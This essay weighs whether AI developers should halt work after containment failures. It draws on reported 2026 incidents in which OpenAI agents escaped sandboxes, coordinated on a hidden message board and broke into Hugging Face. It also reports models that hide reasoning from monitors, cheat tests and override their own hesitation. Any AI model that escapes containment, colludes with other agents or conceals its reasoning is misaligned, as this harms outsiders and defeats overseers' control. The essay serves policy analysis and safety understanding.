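# Whether AI developers should halt work when they cannot contain their own systems

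## Containment, safety frameworks and the kinds of halt

Companies that build the most capable AI models run them in closed computing environments before release, and in 2026 models at several of these companies got out. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's models gained internet access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later reported that the models had been running with reduced safeguards, and that a research model it kept for internal use had driven most of the activity. The company paused some of its training, tightened its controls and then continued. In September another of its models got out, and the company paused again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had incidents of its own. These incidents raise the question of whether a company that cannot contain its own model should have to stop work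 and, if so, which work and until when.

Containment here means the technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect while a company trains, tests or uses it. A containment failure happens when a model reaches systems, networks or other agents that its developer meant to keep from it. This can happen without the model breaking anything, for example if somebody left a connection open.

### How developers train, test and contain a model

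Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict data. In later reinforcement learning (RL) runs, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Many useful tasks require more than producing text. A model can hardly learn to repair software, for example, unless it can run the software and check the repair, so developers let it execute code and give it tools such as a search engine. A model that works through a long task in this way, choosing its own next step, is an agent. RL has a known weakness, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer intends.

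Tests for dangerous abilities also require tools. Testers want to know the most that a model could do in the wrong hands, and Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when prompted differently or given more to work with. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests with its strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software it has, and still treats the score as a lower bound. So the test most likely to reveal a dangerous model also depends most on containment. In July OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails because it expected the models to stay contained, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

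Staff also use models in their own work before release, or without any release, which is called internal deployment. This used to look like a company's private business, but in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

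Three kinds of technical measure separate an unreleased model from those people. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems, so any damage from faulty or hostile code stays inside. Network isolation adds a barrier around the machines that host the sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as preventing an attacker, human or model, who takes over one task or supporting service from using it to reach the internet or the company's other networks.

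Full isolation is difficult in practice because a training cluster has to keep logs, verify who is logging in and send out measurements. After July OpenAI cut many of its clusters' outside connections but kept some for these purposes. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, Business Standard reported. In October the company resumed training its most advanced models with no internet access.

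Monitoring detects what the barriers let through but does not block it, so it helps only if somebody acts in time. In the system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word-fragments in which a model produces text) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first detection. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Before July, it monitored mainly internal deployment and large RL runs, and did not cover some other work in which models used tools.

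### Safety frameworks and where they came from

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangers it tests its most capable models for and what it will do if it finds them. Such frameworks date back to 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and was renamed METR that December, proposed what "responsible scaling policies" in general should contain. Scaling here means making systems more capable by any route. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to name the observations that would show it was unsafe to go on, the protections it would need by then, and the tests that would give early warning. If a model passes the limit and protections can't catch up quickly, the developer should be ready to pause further gains in capability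 until they do. The paper also asks for accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer is keeping to its policy.

METR meant the proposal to appeal to people who disagreed about nearly everything else. Those who expected catastrophe soon could expect the tests to force a stop, while those who thought the worry premature could expect the tests to find no danger and impose little burden. METR thought voluntary commitments would not be enough, and it doubted whether anyone could yet build tests that caught real warning signs without constant false alarms. It also suggested that in some scenarios a developer might continue past its own limit if it believed its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

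Such promises are called if-then commitments. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment, X is the ability to talk a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, which would give untrained people the model and see whether they could build and release the weapon, so testers use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails the easier test would very likely fail the real one, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. The remedy is to set the capability threshold, the described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, low enough to leave a margin. A developer following this rule will therefore sometimes stop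 for a model that was not dangerous.

By September 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework with some provision for pausing. Governments had also taken up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced voluntary commitments from 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all three developers among the 16, along with Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai.

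The Seoul promise to stop is conditional, though people often cite it as a flat one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, says each company will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. This is a real commitment, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its mitigations suffice. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. None of the eight numbered commitments specifically addresses an escape, but a company could include one in its thresholds, since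 the text lets it define them by safeguards and circumstances as well as by capability.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the finding or event that, under a rule, requires a stated response. In the if-then commitments, the trigger is a capability found in testing. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached Critical, the top level of hacking ability in its framework. This evidence counted whether or not Astra had escaped from anything, and OpenAI kept a significant share of Astra work on hold until that work could move to more secure environments. OpenAI described this as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

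A developer may also stop because it judges its safeguards inadequate. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The model had not yet been trained, so it had produced no worrying test results and could not have escaped.

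On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company stopped training its most advanced models as a result. The task was not a hacking test, and OpenAI attributed the escape to a gap in its network restrictions.

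The same model can set off any one of these triggers without the others. If a model's hacking scores are well below any threshold but a red team (people or agents whom a company sets to attack its own defences) finds a hole in the sandbox, the safeguards have failed even though the model has done nothing. If a testing partner mistakenly leaves the environment online and the model logs in to a stranger's server, there has been an incident, though the model may have needed little skill. NDTV reported that, according to Anthropic's filing, an error in tests with an outside partner left the environment connected, and four models reached real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A model that scores above a threshold in an environment with every hole closed sets off only the capability trigger.

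A model that escapes has shown some ability and exposed a weakness in its containment. A developer can therefore treat an escape as new evidence and rerun its tests, and the published policies mostly take this approach. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that if it had reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected, it would check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. This is an escalation, meaning a required response short of a halt.

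OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets out a separate process for incidents. Staff assess the event, investigate its cause, contain it, fix the underlying problem and determine whether they must report it. The published outline does not mention stopping training. The framework classes a model's evasion of its developer's controls as "loss of control", but the risk tiers for that category are based on models' capabilities, and OpenAI calls most of those tiers exploratory. A rule triggered by the escape itself would not be hard to write. One forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, drafts commitments that somebody might have written in 2020, and the conditions for a pause include an AI breaking out of containment in a toy example.

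### How much stops

A halt means stopping specified work until a condition is met, and that work can be very limited in scope. Under OpenAI's August rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity in question while all other work continues.

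A wider halt covers a class of work. Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A halt can also apply to one model wherever it is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Transformer reported that in one case the model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted results it had been told to keep private. OpenAI improved its safeguards and later returned the model to internal use.

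Halts to training itself go further than these, and may cover one run, one stage such as RL, or all frontier training. A company can also withhold a model from customers while it continues to improve it. From the start, OpenAI set different limits for release and development. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) barred the company from releasing a model whose risk, after safeguards, it rated above "medium", but let it keep developing one rated "high" and required it to stop development only at "critical".

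Any of these halts needs a restart condition that specifies what must be true, and who must confirm it, before work resumes. Kahn reported that OpenAI's condition for ending the September halt was to validate the repair and do more red-teaming. The condition for its largest planned RL run, which was on hold in August, was looser. The company wanted to check its safeguards in smaller runs and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

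News reports use "pause" for all these kinds of halt. The title of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests that all training stopped and then restarted, which makes the halt sound both broader and shorter than it was. OpenAI had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced this on 18 August, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing, while the largest planned RL run was still on hold. NDTV's headline has Anthropic halting "AI training", but the filing reports a delay to one base model. In September, reports again referred to training, but this time the word was too narrow because the halt also covered inference, which means running a model for any purpose, including testing. Kahn reported that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves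 itself, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models remained stopped.

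## The arguments for and against halting after a containment failure

A developer whose model has got out can respond without stopping anything. It can patch the hole, tighten its monitoring and write up the incident. The case for a halt has to show why that isn't enough. Laid out in steps, it goes:

1. While a developer trains or tests a model, its other safeguards depend on containment.
2. A containment failure shows that the developer misjudged the model or its own defences.
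3. The next model will be more capable than the one that got out.
4. The harm from an escape falls on outsiders who did not consent to the risk.
5. Nobody can undo some of the harms that an escape might cause.
6. The developer should therefore stop the work that relied on the failed containment until it can show that the containment now holds.

### How well the premises hold up

Other safeguards depend on containment, and the work that depends on it most is testing for dangerous abilities and reinforcement learning with tools. In the latter, containment matters because nobody yet knows what habits the training has produced. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face partly because they had cheated on a test during training without being caught. During pretraining a model has no tools to misuse, so a flaw in the sandbox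 is a poor reason to stop that stage, unless the worry is about the model it will produce.

If the sandbox fails, monitoring is the obvious fallback, but the newest models are harder to monitor. Developers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. According to Hindustan Times, when testers told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a reading problem without writing about it, the model gave up and wrote out its reasoning. Astra wrote unrelated text instead and still got the answer right. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI and is "deeply worried" by the trend, said Astra also hid its thinking most when it knew that someone was monitoring it.

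Whether an escape proves a misjudgement depends on what the developer expected. In July OpenAI expected its sandbox to hold, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the breach for several days. So OpenAI had misjudged its monitoring as well as its barriers. In Anthropic's case, an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, and one model reasoned that it was probably on a simulated internet. Anthropic had misjudged the set-up, and it learned less about what the model would knowingly do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also launched an attack by accident during a test. A developer could answer the charge of misjudgement by showing that it had forecast escapes at about the rate they happened and had accepted that rate, but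 only if it had written the forecast down beforehand.

If training continues, the next model will almost certainly be more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic, cites a METR finding from November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But a more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to escape, and defenders can use better models to look for holes, so growing capability is a reason to halt only if a halt lets the defences catch up, which it sometimes can. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had put off pretraining its next model, moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work over a few months and was moving more than a hundred others. It could have moved them without delaying anything,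 but then the model they were preparing for would have arrived sooner.

Containment failures can affect outsiders who never agreed to the risk. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. But lack of consent doesn't by itself justify a halt, just as nobody grounds airliners merely because they fly over people who never bought a ticket. It does mean that the developer shouldn't decide alone, because it will give less weight to strangers' losses than to its own delay.

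The evidence is weakest for irreversible harm. Transformer describes a case that control researchers at the frontier companies are trying to prevent, in which an escaped model copies itself and the research code to a server outside the company. Halting work at the company would then do little to stop the copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could build persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The July breach did not go that far, and OpenAI and Hugging Face contained it. The argument for halting to prevent irreversible harm therefore rests on a forecast, but waiting for proof would mean waiting until the harm had happened.

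Even if all five premises are granted, they support stopping only the work that relied on the failed containment. The case for stopping all frontier training needs a further premise, that no repair the developer can make deserves trust. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, hold a view close to this premise. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will turn out to be.

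### Who wants to stop what

Politicians and campaigners make the widest demands. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying of a car racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to "immediately stop the creation of these superhuman, autonomous AI systems". He told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). These advocates would object to the systems that companies are trying to build even if a sandbox could contain them perfectly, so an escape mostly confirms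 what they already thought.

Some of the people who build the systems now want training to stop as well. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders believed the problem could be fixed while others wanted training halted. They worried about reward hacking that gets around a model's guardrails, and that the most advanced internal models had begun to hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people checking it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had found no reliable technical way to control these models' behaviour in internal tests. One researcher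 expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", after which many current schemes would stop working, according to the Axios report as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared that executives would put profit first. The figure of two dozen counts sources, including some who thought the problem could be fixed, so outsiders can't tell how many wanted training to stop. But employees can know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't, and their warning goes against their own financial and career interests. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.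 OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply seems right, and it is awkward for the company. If a model is dangerous even when only staff can use it, withholding it from customers leaves much of the risk in place, and the remaining options are to control it better or not to train it.

A larger group wants to slow down but not stop. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition on 28 July, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier," Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in a September post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders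 Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute called the July breach a warning shot, and its letter to the White House sought an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk.

The developers have acted on the narrowest view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company "paused" its own testing after July while it improved its sandboxing. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic held in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Less than three weeks later, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

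### What one escape shows

The disagreement is partly about evidence. A developer may have hundreds of uneventful runs to set against a single escape. Simple statistics show how much evidence each provides.

Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times in the same sandbox, under the same conditions, and it never escapes. The true escape rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. At any higher rate, 100 clean runs would be less than 5% likely, so about 3% is the 95% upper bound. If the model escapes once in the 100 runs, the same calculation, using the chance of one escape or none, puts the upper bound at about 4.7%.

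One escape in 100 runs raises the 95% upper bound on the escape rate only from 3% to 4.7%, which a developer could cite as a reason to carry on. The lower bound changes far more. With no escapes, the rate could be zero, but with one, the 95% lower bound is about 1 in 2,000. A developer that believed its escape rate was 1 in 10,000 would see an escape within 100 runs only about 1% of the time, so it has to conclude that it was either unlucky or wrong about the rate.

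When containment fails, the developer is usually more likely to have misjudged the risk than to have been unlucky. Suppose, for illustration, that before a test of 100 runs, a developer was 90% sure that the system would escape in 1 run in 10,000 and gave a 10% chance to a rate of 1 in 100. One escape in the test is about 37 times as likely under the higher rate, so after seeing it the developer should put the probability of the higher rate at about 81%. A single failure can therefore reasonably overturn a confident judgement, despite the objection that one incident proves nothing.

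After a containment failure, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one escape occurs during those runs, the developer needs about 47,000 in total. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for RL, where a training run of a million attempts would produce about 100 escapes.

Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, a rate of about 8% with a 95% upper bound of roughly 13.5%. An unsanctioned action is not necessarily an escape. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so the pooled rate is probably too low for that model and too high for the others. Such bounds are meaningful only when the runs are comparable.

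Runs from different points in training are not comparable, because each RL update changes the model and may make it more likely to get round a barrier. Thirty thousand runs without a containment failure are evidence only about the version tested. But a developer that restarted the count after every update would never finish it.

The calculation also treats runs as independent, each with the same chance of escape. But escape depends largely on whether the model can find a flaw in the containment. A model that can't find the flaw fails every time, and once it can, it may succeed every time. Clean runs of a weaker version are therefore weak evidence that a stronger one will stay contained. Agents that can exchange messages can also share what they find, so their runs aren't independent, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

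So counting alone can't justify restarting. The developer also needs an explanation of how the model got out, a reason to think the repair closes that route and similar ones, and evidence that attackers at least as capable as the next model have tried to get through. Engineers call a structured argument like this, with evidence for each step, a safety case.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A developer can be very uncertain about the escape rate and still know what to do, if stopping is cheap compared with the harm at stake. The rule is to halt if the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay:

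*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that continuing leads to serious harm before the developer would have fixed the defences anyway, and *r* is the share of that risk that the halt removes. *H* is the size of the harm to everyone affected, and *C* is the loss caused by the delay. The halt breaks even when *p* equals *C* divided by *r* × *H*. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the rule. The larger harm is on the scale of the botnet harm Amodei warned about.

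| Halt | Cost of delay | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance if the harm is $1 billion | Break-even chance if the harm is $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected work only, two weeks | $100 million | 50% | 20% | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,500) |
| All frontier training, two months | $10 billion | 80% | Never worth it | 4.2% (about 1 in 24) |

If the worst outcome is a billion-dollar break-in, the wide halt costs more than the harm it would prevent, and even the narrow halt is justified only if the risk is fairly high. If the worst outcome is on the scale of the botnet, the narrow halt is worth its cost at a 1 in 1,500 chance of that outcome.

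Applying the rule properly means comparing a wide halt with a narrow one as well as with doing nothing. At a 5% chance of the $300 billion harm, the wide halt is $2 billion better than doing nothing, while the narrow halt is $7.4 billion better. Moving from the narrow halt to the wide one costs an extra $9.9 billion and removes a further 30% of the risk, which is worth it only if the chance of harm is above 11%. An advocate of stopping all training has to show that the wider halt is worth the extra cost, which depends a good deal on whether the problem lies in one sandbox or in the models.

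The rule also shows why consent matters to the decision. Suppose the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, because the rest falls on strangers who will never recover their losses. It then counts a $300 billion harm as $30 billion, and its break-even chance for the narrow halt rises from 0.07% to 0.7%. At any chance between those two figures, the halt is worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the company, even if the company acts in good faith.

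For the widest halts, the result depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can settle. Hindustan Times reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. On that view, *H* is so large that almost any delay is worthwhile. But delay can harm more than the company's finances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, more people will die with every month of delay. People who accept both estimates can use the rule to justify nearly anything. The rule is much more useful in the narrow case, where the delay is short and the developer knows roughly what it would lose.

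### The objections

A developer that halts alone loses ground to rivals that keep working. Perrigo estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the July attack. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. For a developer three months ahead, a six-week halt would use up about half the lead, and a two-week halt about 15%. This is a serious objection to a long halt by one company, though rules that bound every developer would make it much weaker. It is a weak reason to keep using a broken sandbox, because a rival's progress doesn't make another escape less likely.

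Sceptics add that calls for a pause are self-serving. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, argues that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. That suspicion may be fair when a company asks everyone to stop, but a company that stops alone after its own failure gains no such advantage. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, regards the companies' requests for government help as requests for protection from competition. Yet he also says that any of them can slow down without anyone's approval, which supports a developer's freedom to halt by itself.

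One argument against halting is that researchers may need frontier models to make frontier models safe. Astra's ability to disguise its reasoning gives this some support, because it did not show up in GPT-5.6 Sol, and researchers who had only the older model would have had nothing to study. But stopping the training of new models leaves the existing ones available, and Amodei himself, quoted in The Indian Express, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The argument is stronger against a halt that covers all use of a model, as OpenAI's did in September, because that also stops safety research. Developers can exempt such research. Anthropic, for example, is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help to improve its successors, and Mynavi News reports that researchers can use the model for security and safety work during the wait if the company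 has found it safe for internal use.

The record so far is weak evidence that escapes are merely a nuisance that companies can manage. Models have broken into several organisations and no catastrophe has followed, but by the arithmetic used above, five escapes without a catastrophe are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 45% per escape. Nobody thinks the chance is close to that, but their reasons rest on what the models were trying to do and how able they were, and both can change with the next model. The record does support matching the response to the seriousness of the incident. A developer that stops everything after a trivial incident will find it harder to persuade its staff and investors to stop the next time, when the danger may be real.

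Many of the defects were also ordinary, which suggests that developers could patch them without halting work. The contractor's open connection was the kind of avoidable error that security teams routinely fix, and Hindustan Times reads Amodei as all but admitting that the summer's incidents could have been avoided. But a patch closes only one route, and OpenAI's repairs after July did not prevent the September escape. A network defect also explains how a model could get out, but not why it did. The objection does justify limiting the length of a halt. When the cause is known and narrow, the halt should last only as long as it takes to repair the defect and test the repair by attacking it.

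Some people in the field expect containment to fail eventually, because a sufficiently capable model will find a way through any barrier people can build. They conclude that safety will ultimately depend on alignment and that time spent on sandboxes is wasted. They may well be right about alignment, but a developer can't yet verify that a model is aligned, and it has to keep the model somewhere while it tries. An escape is also evidence about alignment if the model knew what it was doing, as OpenAI's apparently did in July. Anyone who holds this view ought to want more from a developer before it restarts, since a better sandbox wouldn't make the model aligned.

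The last objection is that chips keep arriving and training methods keep improving during a halt, so when work resumes the developer can jump straight to a much larger model and skip the intermediate ones that would have given warning. This objection is negligible for the short halts that developers have actually made but serious for a stop of several years. If, for illustration, the computing power available for a single training run grows fourfold each year, it grows by about 5% in two weeks, doubles in six months and grows sixteenfold in two years. A restart condition can partly address this by limiting how much larger the next model may be.

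### Why Amodei rejects a general stop

Amodei (2026) makes the best-known case against stopping, though he is not optimistic about the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely, "we would stop".

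The strongest form of the argument against halting starts from the fact that several companies in more than one country can build powerful AI, and no authority can make them all stop. If only the willing stop, the most careful developers lose their lead and the others carry on the dangerous work. A careful company near the front can also change how its rivals behave. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies take more interest in the practice. The size of the risk also depends on how carefully people train, test and guard each model. If the summer's escapes came from carelessness, the remedy is to take more care, and to go slowly enough to do so. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is meant as an example.

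This is a good argument against the demands of Sanders and Aguirre. It is much weaker against halting the affected work after an escape. Such a halt needs no agreement with China, gives up few of the benefits, and is one way a company might build AI safely. Amodei seems to accept this in practice, since Anthropic paused some of its own training in the summer.

Critics have questioned whether Amodei's reasons are consistent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If it would, the only remaining obstacle is feasibility, which governments could work on. If it would not, Amodei's case has to rest on his other two reasons. Leahy and Gabe say they have met investors, politicians and people in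 AI safety who privately think a stop would be good but don't advocate it because they judge it infeasible. Nothing in Amodei's essay suggests that he is one of them, but whether a stop is feasible and whether it is desirable are separate questions that need separate evidence.

Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects he would find out if it couldn't. This is the weak point in the promise to stop, because such a promise needs an observable trigger. A model escaping its developer's control is one of the few triggers that outsiders could also see.

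## The Hugging Face breach and the dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. For each task, the model must write a working attack on a named flaw in a piece of software. A successful attack uncovers a short piece of data, the flag, which the agent submits as proof. OpenAI was running the test on several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and an agent that rarely gives up will eventually try something other than the assigned attack when a task has no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

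### Escapes before July

Agents had escaped their sandboxes well before the attack. Each time, they got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in that service asking other agents for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and get into the network. The staff advised that the run could continue.

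The activity continued for another week, until it crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. They closed the known route and had a rebuilt service running early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Other people at OpenAI had seen it in late May and again on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several such signs. A halt in June would have been very narrow, covering one evaluation while someone worked out what the agents were doing.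 OpenAI instead applied a patch and continued, but the patch worked for only two days.

### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. The attack began the next day. Within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and staff messaging.

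*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them all separate. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety group.) Those 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active.

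OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the flags without breaching Hugging Face.

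Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Its intent and caution matter for judging the model's alignment, but Hugging Face still lost the credentials.

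Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tools raised an alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. That was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters for part of the explanation, which is that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated models, and the tests generated data faster than staff could follow.

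Once it knew, OpenAI stopped work in stages. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The investigators put the formal start at 26 June but say virtually all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier escapes during training, the later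 attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

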